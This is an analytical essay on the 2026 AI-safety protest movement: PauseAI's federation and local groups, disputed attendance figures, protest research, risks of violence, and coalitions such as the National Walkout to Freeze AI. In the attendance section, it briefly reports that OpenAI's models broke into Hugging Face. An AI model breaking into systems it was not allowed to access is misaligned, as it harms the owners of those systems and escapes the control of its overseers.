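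The 22% is more informative than a view count, but the 1.8 million is much less reliable. It implies an audience of about eight million, and the founder says his audience figures, based mostly on newspaper circulation, may be too high. Most people who buy a newspaper don't read every article. He estimates that readers spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one. Somebody who reads so briefly is less likely to change their mind than somebody who knows that questions will follow.

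Politicians and their staff read newspapers and magazines, and they give more weight to a report by an independent journalist than to a campaigner's video. This method can't measure that advantage, which depends on readers believing that nobody with a stake in the story paid for the report.

This makes independence the central problem for funded journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which helps reporters specialise in AI, has taken money from Coefficient Giving. Reporters on AI ought to examine Coefficient Giving because it is the field's largest funder. The standard protection is a firewall, under which donors can't choose stories, see drafts or ask for changes, and the newsroom's own editors decide what to publish.

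A firewall protects individual stories from a donor's influence, but the donor still influences which subjects get reporters. If a donor pays for ten journalists to cover AI, readers will see more stories about AI, even if each one is fair. Some of those stories may embarrass the donor's friends, and campaigners who fund journalism in the hope of favourable coverage could be disappointed. Somebody could check for bias by comparing how often Tarbell-supported reporters and their colleagues at the same newspapers cover extinction, whom they quote and how often they criticise AI safety organisations.

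AI companies also have financial ties to the press. The Inquirer's article on sponsored creators discloses that *The Washington Post* has a content partnership with OpenAI. Such disclosures cost nothing and let readers judge for themselves. They would be just as useful on articles by reporters whose jobs an AI safety donor helps fund.

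## Protest and local groups

People who had begun to worry about AI after seeing a video or reading a newspaper article had hardly any campaign groups to join when Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in May 2023. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, and only a handful of people came. In February 2026 about 300 people marched through London with PauseAI's British group and its partners.

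### How a local group starts

PauseAI Germany has a standard way of founding local groups, which da Rui and Fournes describe:

1. A leader comes forward from among the existing volunteers, or PauseAI finds one by approaching people who already follow AI safety.
2. A volunteer who works full-time on local groups plans a first event with people in the city.
3. The same volunteer travels there, helps them hand out flyers and advertise online, and they hold the event.
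4. The new group joins a monthly call with the other local groups and reports its results in a shared table.
5. The national chapter makes sure the group can carry on if its leader leaves.

The chapter offers topics and activities for meetings, but many groups try their own ideas, and other groups copy the ones that work.

Planning for the leader's departure matters because most new groups depend on one or two people. Da Rui and Fournes admit that some groups ended when those people got busy or moved away. In an invented example, each leader has a 40% chance of leaving within a year and nobody replaces those who leave. Ten leaders running one group each would have about six groups left after a year, while the same ten running five groups in pairs would have about four. Having one leader per group keeps more groups going, but each visit by the travelling volunteer then produces only 0.6 lasting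 groups on average, instead of 0.84. Which is better depends on whether PauseAI is shorter of leaders or of people to train them. PauseAI France launched ten local groups in about half a year, but the number that lasted may be lower.

According to PauseAI UK, the main jobs of local groups in Britain are to give a standard talk about AI risk to different audiences, meet local politicians, and advertise protests and arrange transport to them. PauseAI's *Flyering Guide* recommends bringing at least 100 flyers, even on a short outing, and putting up a sign so that passers-by can choose to come over.

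PauseAI also wants the leaders of its national chapters to speak to its organising director every month, and expects at least five new sign-ups a month from a chapter with up to 20 active members. The sign-up target isn't demanding, since about 200 people a month apply to volunteer with the federation. That is roughly 13 for each of its 15 or so national groups, although they are probably spread unevenly.

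PauseAI US asks much more of the volunteers who lead its groups. Its *Local Group Leader* advertisement describes a role of 5 to 15 hours a week that includes recruiting, collecting petition signatures, lobbying officials and getting to know local journalists and activists. Even the minimum is about 22 hours a month, roughly the combined time of seven of the British volunteers who give three hours each behind the scenes. In an earlier advertisement, from April 2025, PauseAI US also asked for knowledge of AI governance. Few towns have somebody with that knowledge, that much spare time and a talent for organising.

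Even people who want to organise a local group can struggle to get started. *Best way to start a local group* describes how its writer applied to start a PauseAI US group, heard nothing for over a month, and set up a coffee meetup in the meantime. The writer had volunteered for PauseAI before but hadn't realised that PauseAI US was a different organisation.

### Why organisers rely on personal ties

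PauseAI's organisers want each leader to train the next ones and volunteers to recruit people they know. They base this partly on research about the American civil rights movement. In 1964, the Freedom Summer campaign took volunteers, most of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to register black voters. The work was dangerous, and three civil rights workers were murdered near the start.

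The sociologist Doug McAdam later used the application forms to compare 720 people who went with 239 who withdrew after the organisers accepted them. His *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) found that both groups believed strongly in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have been activists before. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that conviction alone doesn't get people to act.

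They also cite Damon Centola's work on complex contagion, the spread of behaviour that people adopt only after several of their contacts have. People can pick up a piece of news from one acquaintance, but somebody who might look foolish for warning about extinction usually needs to see several people they trust do it first. In an experiment that Centola published in 2010, 1,528 people joined online networks in which they could see whether their contacts had signed up for a health forum. About 54% signed up in networks where people's contacts also knew each other, compared with about 38% in networks with random links.

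Both studies are sound, but neither closely matches PauseAI's situation. McAdam studied people who had already applied to do something dangerous, while joining a lawful march past an office is fairly safe. In Centola's experiment, signing up for the forum took almost no effort and embarrassed nobody. PauseAI UK says it grows automatically as worried people search online and find it, which they can do without knowing a member. Personal ties may do more to keep these people involved than to recruit them.

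Friends tend to resemble each other, so a movement that started among people interested in AI safety could keep drawing from the same circles if it recruits through friends. PauseAI needs many kinds of voters to impress politicians, so it probably needs to recruit strangers too.

### A federation with a shared message

PauseAI set out how it works internationally in a Federation Charter in March 2026. PauseAI (2026) distinguishes local groups, which can be quite informal, from chapters, which have shown they can run long campaigns and keep a core team together. A new local group needs approval from the head of its country's chapter or from the organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. National groups typically have their own website and legal entity, and PauseAI gives them small grants and handles much of the technical work of signing up members.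 Most still depend on volunteers.

Every PauseAI chapter accepts the same values, mission, public positions, advice on messaging and code of conduct. A chapter may add to these but not contradict them, and it decides nearly everything else for itself. Local groups pass regional press requests to their national chapter, which passes important ones to PauseAI's communications director.

PauseAI enforces its rules mainly through its power to revoke a chapter's licence to use its name. It also plans to own the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use, but hadn't finished arranging this by mid-2026. The threat of losing the name works best on weak chapters. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff, so it could probably survive under another name.

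PauseAI US was never part of the federation, so when the two fell out, PauseAI had no licence to revoke and could only withdraw its endorsement. Its reason, quoted in the comments under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, was that attacking people's character conflicts with its commitment to nonviolence. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, often condemns people who work at AI companies, and some people in AI safety, by name on social media. PauseAI US's development director defends this in the discussion under da Rui and Fournes's appeal. He says that people who join AI companies otherwise hear mostly praise, and that Elmore confronts them with the belief that their work is wrong.

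One reader of the appeal predicted that the public would go on crediting and blaming PauseAI and PauseAI US for each other's actions. This seems right, since even a former PauseAI volunteer mixed them up. Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's position he would probably change its name to get away from PauseAI US. PauseAI would lose a lot by doing so, because people find it by searching for its name and the name contains its demand.

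### Four groups that people confuse

Stop AI and Stop the AI Race are separate from both PauseAI organisations. The video-maker Michaël Trazzi founded Stop the AI Race, which held its first march in San Francisco in March 2026. The marchers wanted all the leading AI companies to pause at the same time (Dada, 2026, *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*). By November the demand had changed to a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence, according to *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in La Nación.

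| Group | What it demands | What it mainly does |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A global pause on the most powerful AI until binding safety standards are in place | Lawful marches, local groups, contact with politicians |
| PauseAI US | A treaty against smarter-than-human AI until people know how to make it safe, plus federal and state laws | Local groups, lobbying, protests, public criticism of people at AI companies |
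| Stop AI | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices |
| Stop the AI Race | A simultaneous pause by the leading companies, and later a US–China treaty | Marches past AI companies' offices, sometimes in many cities at once |

PauseAI and Stop AI differ more in tactics than in demands. PauseAI wants a pause until AI is safe and Stop AI wants a permanent ban, but either policy would require a company to stop its most advanced work immediately. Stop AI's members deliberately break the law and accept arrest, which PauseAI avoids.

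The groups also share supporters. In March, PauseAI members joined Trazzi's march, and in July marchers held a giant "PAUSE AI" banner outside OpenAI. The French PauseAI group led the Paris march on Trazzi's day of action in November. Adding up the groups' attendance figures would therefore count many people more than once.

### How many people come

Organisers counted more than 300 people at a protest in London on 28 February 2026, according to PauseAI (2026). PauseAI's partner Pull the Plug estimated 500. Local journalists reported hundreds of marchers in San Francisco in July (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*) and about two dozen people at a rally there in September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

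| Date | Place | Reported size | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2026 | London | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| 28 February 2026 | London | 500 | Pull the Plug, quoted by PauseAI UK |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Dada, without a source |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Hundreds | Hunter |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 | AFP, in La Nación |
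| 14 November 2026 | Paris | About 100 | The organiser, in La Nación |
| Late November 2026 | London | Hundreds | Anadolu, in Yeni Şafak |

Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, says the February march was too big for anyone to see all of it at once, and that his figures usually mean the largest number present at one time. The total who took part is always higher because people come and go. That could explain part of the gap between the estimates of 300 and 500, although both come from organisers who benefit from a large crowd.

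The San Francisco protests in September and November were smaller than the July march, although OpenAI had disclosed in the meantime that its models had broken into Hugging Face. An alarming incident therefore didn't bring more people to protests there, at least within four months. The September rally was on a Thursday morning, which explains much of its low attendance, but the November march was on a Saturday.

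Trazzi's movement spread to about twenty cities, where it held rallies on 14 November. If 30 people (an invented figure) attended in each of the 18 cities other than San Francisco and Paris, the total for the day was about 800. Katia Bravo, a student at Berkeley, told AFP that the movement may sound like a whisper, but that many people whispering together make a lot of noise, according to Zougla.

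### Does attendance double every seven months?

PauseAI UK claims that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. In the comments, Miller answers a critic he calls Michael. This is probably Trazzi, because the critic thanks Miller for hosting a screening, apparently of Trazzi's film.

The critic points out that PauseAI and Pull the Plug had equal numbers at the February march, so only about 150 of the 300 people came for PauseAI. He puts the number of people marching for a pause at roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years, and doubts that these figures show a doubling every seven months.

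The doubling time is the number of months that passed divided by log₂(last attendance ÷ first attendance). The critic says turnout was the same in November 2023 and May 2024, so either month could be the starting point, with 20 people. The table gives the doubling time in months, up to February 2026:

| People counted in February 2026 | Starting in November 2023 | Starting in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
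| 150 (PauseAI's half) | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| 300 (everyone) | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| 500 (Pull the Plug's estimate) | 5.8 | 4.5 |

PauseAI UK's figure matches the doubling time calculated from the earlier starting point with the whole crowd of 300 counted. Excluding the partner's marchers raises the doubling time to over nine months. Also starting half a year later brings it back to about seven months, so the choice of starting point matters about as much as the critic's correction.

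Miller replies that 150 is a bit too low, because PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many people came for both. The sign-ups allow a rough check. By the critic's account, more than 100 people signed up for a protest outside Google DeepMind in June 2025 and about 75 came. In February, 227 people signed up through PauseAI. If three-quarters of them came, that is about 170 people, which slightly supports Miller but is much closer to 150 than to 300. The June protest is also a problem for the critic, because his series has no figure near 75.

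Miller accepts most of the criticism and says he didn't mean seven months as a precise number. He says a protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he was busy, and that attendance always depends heavily on the work put into organising. A year later he told the press that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last", which the February 2025 protest contradicts.

His explanation also weakens PauseAI UK's theory of why it grows. PauseAI UK thinks the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve. On this theory, as AI improves, more people become worried, and the movement grows without having to persuade anyone. But if turnout depends mainly on organisers' effort, it is a poor measure of how many people have become worried. Pew's surveys have found no rise in Americans' concern since 2023, even though AI has improved greatly.

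A bell curve doesn't produce steady exponential growth. If the threshold starts three standard deviations from the average and moves one standard deviation closer at each step, the share of people who are worried rises from 0.13% to 2.3%, then to 16%, then to 50%. It grows 17-fold, then sevenfold, then threefold. Growth could stay exponential for a while if AI improved ever faster, but the early protests would still be a poor guide to the later ones.

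The November march in London could have tested the claim, but attendance was reported as "hundreds". At PauseAI UK's growth rate, 300 people would become about 730 in nine months, and 150 would become about 370, so "hundreds" fits both. PauseAI UK had also wanted its next big protest to be at least twice as large as February's, but the press reports don't show whether it succeeded.

PauseAI UK's most ambitious hope is a march of a million people. Attendance starting at 300 and doubling every seven months would take nearly seven years to reach that size. PauseAI UK considers steady growth too slow, so it imagines that an AI catastrophe short of extinction suddenly brings people out. The critic gives a 50% chance that the growth continues, a 10% chance of a suitable catastrophe and a 10% chance that the government then responds, or 0.5% overall. Miller would put the chance of the catastrophe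 at 30% and thinks a government response would be fairly likely after one. With 50% for the response (an invented figure), the total becomes 7.5%. Most of the disagreement is about how governments behave in an emergency, and it can't be settled with attendance figures.

### What research on other protests found

The effect of a protest is hard to measure, because places with large protests usually have many people who already agree with the protesters. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem by studying the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009, when conservatives in more than 500 places protested against taxes and government spending. It compares counties where it rained that day with counties that had been equally likely to get rain but stayed dry.

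Rain reduced attendance at the rallies, and this affected the congressional elections of 2010. Republicans did about one percentage point better in counties where the rallies had been dry. The researchers estimate that each extra protester led to well over one extra Republican vote. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively if their districts had held large rallies.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests and fell in counties near violent ones. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, to estimate that violence by protesters moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election. News coverage helps explain the difference, since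 it focused on civil rights when protests were nonviolent and on crime and disorder when they were violent.

A radical flank is the part of a movement that uses more extreme tactics or makes more extreme demands than the rest. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested its effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when they read about one that only made radical demands. If this holds for AI, Stop AI makes PauseAI look more reasonable when it blocks doors, but its demand for a permanent ban doesn't have that effect.

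The radical group itself usually loses support. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, blocked a motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The survey had no control group, so something else in the news could have contributed.

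AI protests differ from all of these in ways that mostly make large effects less likely. The small number of protests and the lack of a sympathetic major party are bigger differences than the size of each crowd. The Tea Party held rallies in hundreds of places on one day. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended, or around 900 to 1,600 per place if there were 500, only a few times as many as marched in London. Tea Party supporters could then vote for a party that wanted much of what they wanted, but no major party in Britain or the United States campaigns for a pause. Even if each of the 150 marchers in San Francisco produced ten votes, 1,500 votes wouldn't decide a congressional election there.

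Wasow's findings on nonviolence apply even less to AI protests. The civil rights protests he studied were most effective when police or vigilantes attacked peaceful marchers, which made the injustice visible on the news. People who march past OpenAI behind a band face no such attacks, and the danger they warn of is hard to photograph. His finding on violence is more relevant as a warning, but he studied unrest in many cities at a time of strong racial hostility. One attack by one person would probably do less damage to the cause.

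Crowd size matters less in the radical-flank experiments, because participants only read about the groups, but they do have to notice that the groups are different. Someone who can't tell PauseAI from PauseAI US is unlikely to see one as the moderate alternative to the other, and may blame both.

Even a protest of hundreds can provide photographs for the press. Da Rui and Fournes report that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Guardian* and others illustrated articles about public concern over AI with photographs of the February march, which showed placards demanding a pause. The photographs reached far more people than the march did. Press photographs are probably the most realistic way for protests of this size to influence opinion, although nobody has shown that readers notice the placards.

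### Drift

A growing movement can drift from its purpose as people join for other reasons. PauseAI encourages such people to join, to some extent. It organised the February march with groups that focus on present harms, and it now runs a campaign on jobs to get people talking about catastrophe. PauseAI UK similarly uses job losses and autonomous weapons to introduce the subject of extinction. Da Rui and Fournes say people who came to the February march because of present harms ended up supporting a pause at the assembly that followed. This suggests the approach can work, but the organisers are describing their own event, and people who stay for an assembly after a march are unusually interested.

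PauseAI's name is useful because it makes it hard for the group to stop asking for a pause. Volunteers also have to keep conversations on topic. A founding director of PauseAI Australia says that when politicians or journalists bring up data centres, the group sticks to the facts and then returns to the risk of extinction.

Companies or politicians could also take over a movement's demands. One reader of da Rui and Fournes's appeal passed on the worry that public pressure might produce rules that protect the largest AI companies, but still favoured campaigning for a stop. Another reader replied that any attempt at regulation, including quiet lobbying, carries this risk.

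Members might catch such problems at meetings, as an example from PauseAI shows. A volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment that would consider how much companies contribute to catastrophic risk. When an Australian director raised this with representatives of other chapters, one who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies could set up a sham body to certify themselves, and gave examples of greenwashing. The group caught the problem because one representative had relevant experience, which a fast-growing movement can't count on.

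### Looking opposed to technology

PauseAI says in its charter that it is "not anti-technology" and doesn't want AI development to stop permanently. Many of its supporters like the technology. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who joined the November march in San Francisco, called today's AI extraordinary and carried a placard he had made with it.

Journalists don't always pass this on. Torrez's report on the September rally described people expressing disapproval of artificial intelligence, and a social media post about the November march in New York called the participants "anti-AI demonstrators". Organisers can give reporters a careful press release, but they can't control the headline or other protesters' placards. Stop the AI Race also sent a speaker to the October walkout, where some signs were about data centres and water.

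PauseAI tries to avoid being labelled anti-technology by keeping its distance from general anti-AI groups, but it also needs more people at its marches. Many of those most willing to march dislike AI in general, and PauseAI would have to turn some of them away to protect its image. Even so, it has so far chosen to work with groups like Pull the Plug. This is sensible while its own marches are small, but it makes the label harder to avoid.

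### Violence

Violence could damage the movement faster than anything else. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from somebody who had been involved with Stop AI, according to *Wired*. Stop AI said it had expelled a member for assaulting another, that he had renounced nonviolence, and that it had warned the police. Nobody attacked the offices. In a more serious incident in 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, though what he had read isn't evidence that any group encouraged him.

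Da Rui and Fournes list violence as the only failure where a slow response could be catastrophic for PauseAI. Every member signs the code of conduct, and PauseAI promises to dissociate itself publicly from anyone who advocates violence. The rule may also affect its funding. A commenter under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* claims that the Survival and Flourishing Fund refuses to support anything resembling a call for violence, even a joke by a fictional character, and that this contributed to PauseAI losing its funding.

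PauseAI also treats attacks on people's character as a breach of nonviolence. Several commenters object that people need to judge one another's character to decide whom to trust, especially when someone runs an AI company. One suggests that PauseAI should stick to facts it can verify, such as a broken promise, and leave judgements of character to individuals. That seems a better rule, because threats and insults call for different responses, and a group that calls both violence makes its warnings about real violence less clear.

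The message itself creates a harder problem because, as another commenter points out, people who really believe somebody is about to kill them don't normally stop at asking for a debate. Most people who fear extinction from AI are peaceful, but a movement that recruits thousands of strangers online can't vet each of them, and expelling a member doesn't stop him from acting alone. PauseAI therefore has to keep explaining why violence is wrong and would fail. It wants governments to sign a treaty, and an attack on a company's staff would give governments a reason to police the protesters instead.

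## Unions, churches and other partner groups

Groups that recruit online mostly find people who were already looking for them. Someone who would never search for PauseAI or click on a video about AI risk may still belong to a union, go to church or get emails from a parents' group, and those organisations can raise the subject with their members. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* points out that people learn which views are reasonable by listening to smart people they trust. It therefore urges readers to talk to friends and colleagues, but the same reasoning should apply to a nurse who hears about AI from her union representative.

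### Who has joined so far

Many kinds of organisation signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), including the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the largest federation of American unions), the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Parents RISE!, alongside PauseAI and ControlAI. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, helped coordinate the declaration. The same month, the institute launched "Protect What's Human", an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

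The declaration has 34 principles, and a signatory may care about only a few of them. Some, such as criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, might make companies more careful with dangerous models, but others, such as labels on AI-generated content, would do nothing about loss of control. A signature is therefore weak evidence that an organisation's leaders worry about catastrophe, and even weaker evidence that they have mentioned it to their members.

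Unions have taken several positions on AI. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, sits on the advisory board of RAISE US, a nonprofit that aims to help American workers move into new careers as AI automates their old jobs, according to AP's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). RAISE US's main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. It started with more than $500 million, over 800 times what PauseAI's international federation has spent since 2023. Retraining helps union members whether or not anyone loses control of AI, so Shuler's choice makes sense. But if retraining were the only response to public worry about AI, the risk of catastrophe would stay the same, even though unions could reasonably call it progress.

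Other unions have been more confrontational. National Nurses United joined the call in October for a freeze on AI development. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) describes a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that tech workers and unions launched with $5 million. It faces more than $100 million from Silicon Valley supporting pro-AI candidates.

Pope Leo XIV has devoted an encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, to AI. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez names him with Bill Gates, Senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon as people who want tighter limits on the technology. He can in principle address more than a billion Catholics, but most will hear about the encyclical only if their priests bring it up. "Tighter limits" could mean limits on weapons or on employers, so his support for them doesn't amount to support for a pause.

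People who live near planned data centres may be the easiest partners to find. The loudest opposition to AI so far has been to new data centres, according to *Pause before you leap* (2026), a feature in the Indian science magazine Shaastra. Some people in AI safety have responded to complaints about data centres by correcting factual errors. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that this does far more harm than good, because it sounds like educated people telling everyone else that they are wrong and stupid. The essay still favours correcting mistakes, as long as campaigners also acknowledge the wider grievance that companies don't care about the places where they build.

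Residents' goals only partly overlap with a pause. A company that can't build in one town will usually try another, so a local victory delays the company and raises its costs without stopping its research. A national moratorium on data centres, however, would limit the computing power available for training new models, whatever its supporters' reasons.

### Humans First and the conservatives

Humans First tries to reach conservatives who distrust big technology companies. Its lobbying arm held the ten-city town hall tour, and its chair, Amy Kremer, is a longtime Republican activist. According to The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the group, she warned when she took the post that the billionaires who had thrown President Trump off social media now wanted unchecked power to develop dangerous AI. Her audience already believes that these billionaires threw Trump off social media, which makes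 her warning about AI easier to accept.

Humans First was originally bipartisan. Its incorporation records list staff of the Center for AI Safety as its first employees, and the Center lent it start-up money, according to Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), which relies on Fox News and NBC News. In April 2026 Humans First decided to work only with conservatives and announced that its progressive staff would leave to form their own organisation.

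On 18 July it held protests around the country against data centres. *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion* (Schmad, 2026), a review for Fox News, found that the group had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for the protests. One organiser near Chicago, a congressional candidate affiliated with the Illinois Green Party, called data centres a "cross-partisan problem". Fox also reported that footage of five protests showed few people.

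Greens and conservatives may have worked together because opposition to data centres really does cross party lines, or Humans First may have struggled to find enough conservatives. The sparse crowds support the second explanation, though Townhall also repeats mockery of the turnout from the Innovation Council, which supports Trump's AI plans and benefits if the protests look small.

There is still a potential audience. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026), an article about a conservative forum in September 2026, reports that AI is dividing the right. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (Javaid, 2026) reports that the two agreed that month to appear together at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, to push Congress to curb AI's effects faster. The split in Humans First suggests that leaders from opposite ends of politics can appear together more easily than their followers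 can work in the same organisation.

### The National Walkout to Freeze AI

The largest American attempt to bring such partners together in 2026 was the National Walkout to Freeze AI on 20 October. Its organiser, Irreplaceable, had launched less than eight weeks earlier. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions founded the group, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). It isn't clear whether any of the progressives who left Humans First were involved.

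Irreplaceable sums up its aims as "a say, a stake, a slowdown". It wants the public to decide how and where companies use AI, the economy to work for everyone, and nobody to develop AI systems that pose existential risks. The walkout's organisers made a demand with the same three parts, calling for an immediate freeze on AI development until the public has a voice in it, along with a share of the economic benefits and protection from catastrophic risks.

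Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners. National Nurses United is the best-known union among them. The other partners include the consumer group Public Citizen, the Women's March, the young climate activists of the Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch and Voters of Tomorrow. A few work mainly on AI, such as Stop the AI Race and Humans in Control, which Gates founded. The list includes no church or openly conservative group.

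To recruit students, Irreplaceable advertised for organisers at $2,000 a week and planned walkouts at more than 100 colleges, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. Each organiser was to handle about a dozen campuses, so nine could cover 100 colleges for $18,000 a week.

On the day, activists rallied in about 50 cities and campuses. Irreplaceable may still have met its target, because some rallies combined several colleges. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that students from seven colleges, including Harvard and MIT, were expected at the Massachusetts State House rally.

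There is no reliable national count of participants. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If that was typical of the 50 places, around 1,200 people took part, but a rally on a busy campus could easily have been larger. Irreplaceable itself draws a comparison with the march for a nuclear freeze on 12 June 1982, when a million people filled Central Park in New York. That campaign had spent about two years winning support in churches and town meetings before the march.

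Extinction was prominent in Irreplaceable's own material. The walkout page quotes seven people, including Sam Altman and a researcher at Anthropic, and five of the quotations mention death or losing control. The page then accuses AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, harming the climate and spying on communities. Local reports suggest that participants cared more about these other complaints:

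- In San Francisco, signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".
- At Florida A&M University, students working with the group Dream Defenders talked about surveillance, and one talked about employers using AI to reject job applicants, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*.
- In Golden, Colorado, the student organiser raised cheating, jobs and the climate. In Denver, the organiser demanded a statewide moratorium and rules on data centres, as Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports.
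- In Boston, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association called for "educators, not ed-tech" and "schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).

Nobody quoted in the reports from Florida, Colorado or Boston mentioned extinction. Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* took its information from Irreplaceable, but its headline described the demand as a freeze on data centres instead of AI development. The article itself mentions the freeze on AI development and the catastrophic risks.

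Irreplaceable hasn't said publicly who funds it. Protos found that the campaign's privacy page names two funds but no donors. Jeremy Ornstein, one of Irreplaceable's strategists, also works for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship has described the campaign as originating at the Center. These links make it plausible, but don't prove, that the Center or its donors contributed money. One sceptic called the campaign astroturfing, meaning a paid-for movement passed off as spontaneous. Paying organisers doesn't justify that charge, since unions do the same, but the campaign will find it much harder to rebut without naming its donors.

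The group's timetable also reflects different thinking from that of many people who fear extinction. In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable plans to build a base in 2026, bring parents, nurses and faith leaders into a coalition in 2027, make AI an election issue in 2028 and have binding federal rules in place by 1 January 2030. This is quick for a new movement, but Rodriguez thinks AI could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. If she is right, a coalition that peaks with the 2028 election will be too late, unless it wins a freeze before then.

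### A looser alliance in London

PauseAI and Pull the Plug had a looser arrangement for the London march in February 2026, to which they brought roughly equal numbers of people. Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier. Each organisation kept its own demand, and the march ended with an assembly where people discussed their fears in small groups and could disagree.

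Transformer found that the march attracted people well beyond those who follow news about AI. Many talked about data centres and water. The environmental group Global Action Plan, which supported the march, was coordinating demonstrations against data centres elsewhere in Britain that weekend. An illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction. Other speakers covered different subjects, and one, a law and technology campaigner, hardly mentioned AI.

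Autonomous weapons might connect these concerns. They already exist, and they make it easy to imagine machines killing people against their makers' wishes. Social Change Lab found that they were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. PauseAI's organising director spoke about them at the march.

In London, PauseAI could keep asking for a pause without persuading its partner, Pull the Plug, to agree. But the two groups' demands could conflict, because Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions on AI, and an assembly could decide that development should continue. The American walkout avoided this problem by having everyone sign up to a freeze, but local groups then reinterpreted that demand. In both countries, it would have been hard to tell from the placards what the crowd wanted a government to do.

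### More people or a clearer demand

Alex McCoy, who led Humans First's work with the left before the split became public, told Transformer that the AI safety movement can never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins forces with groups that have power of their own. He thinks hundreds of people will come to a protest over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, but not because rich technology workers are talking about extinction. In his view, all four issues stem from unaccountable billionaires seeking enormous power.

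This diagnosis unites a coalition, but it omits the risk that a publicly owned laboratory with fully accountable managers could also lose control of a superintelligence. Partners who think billionaires are the whole problem might be satisfied once someone else is in charge.

John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit called GuardRail Now, worries mainly about extinction but says campaigners must take "side roads" to reach people. He would approach anyone anxious about their children, their job or a data centre near the local school. His own blunt talk has backfired. The Center for AI Safety parted with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

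The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that people in the field shouldn't try to build a popular movement. He fears that a movement that takes up everyone's cause will eventually drop existential risk, and that measures that mobilise supporters, such as moratoriums on data centres, often make poor policy. He thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy movement could damage both.

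In a reply under *Interesting post but I think it can be easily misunderstood*, Leicht says he opposes insiders incubating a movement for strategic reasons, because accusations of astroturfing then hurt genuine grassroots groups as well. He doesn't object to citizens organising themselves. Events in 2026 partly support his concern. Staff of the Center for AI Safety helped to start Humans First and apparently Irreplaceable, and critics used the connection against both. But a union doesn't become less genuine because an AI nonprofit asked it to join a protest, and members who disagree can vote their leaders out.

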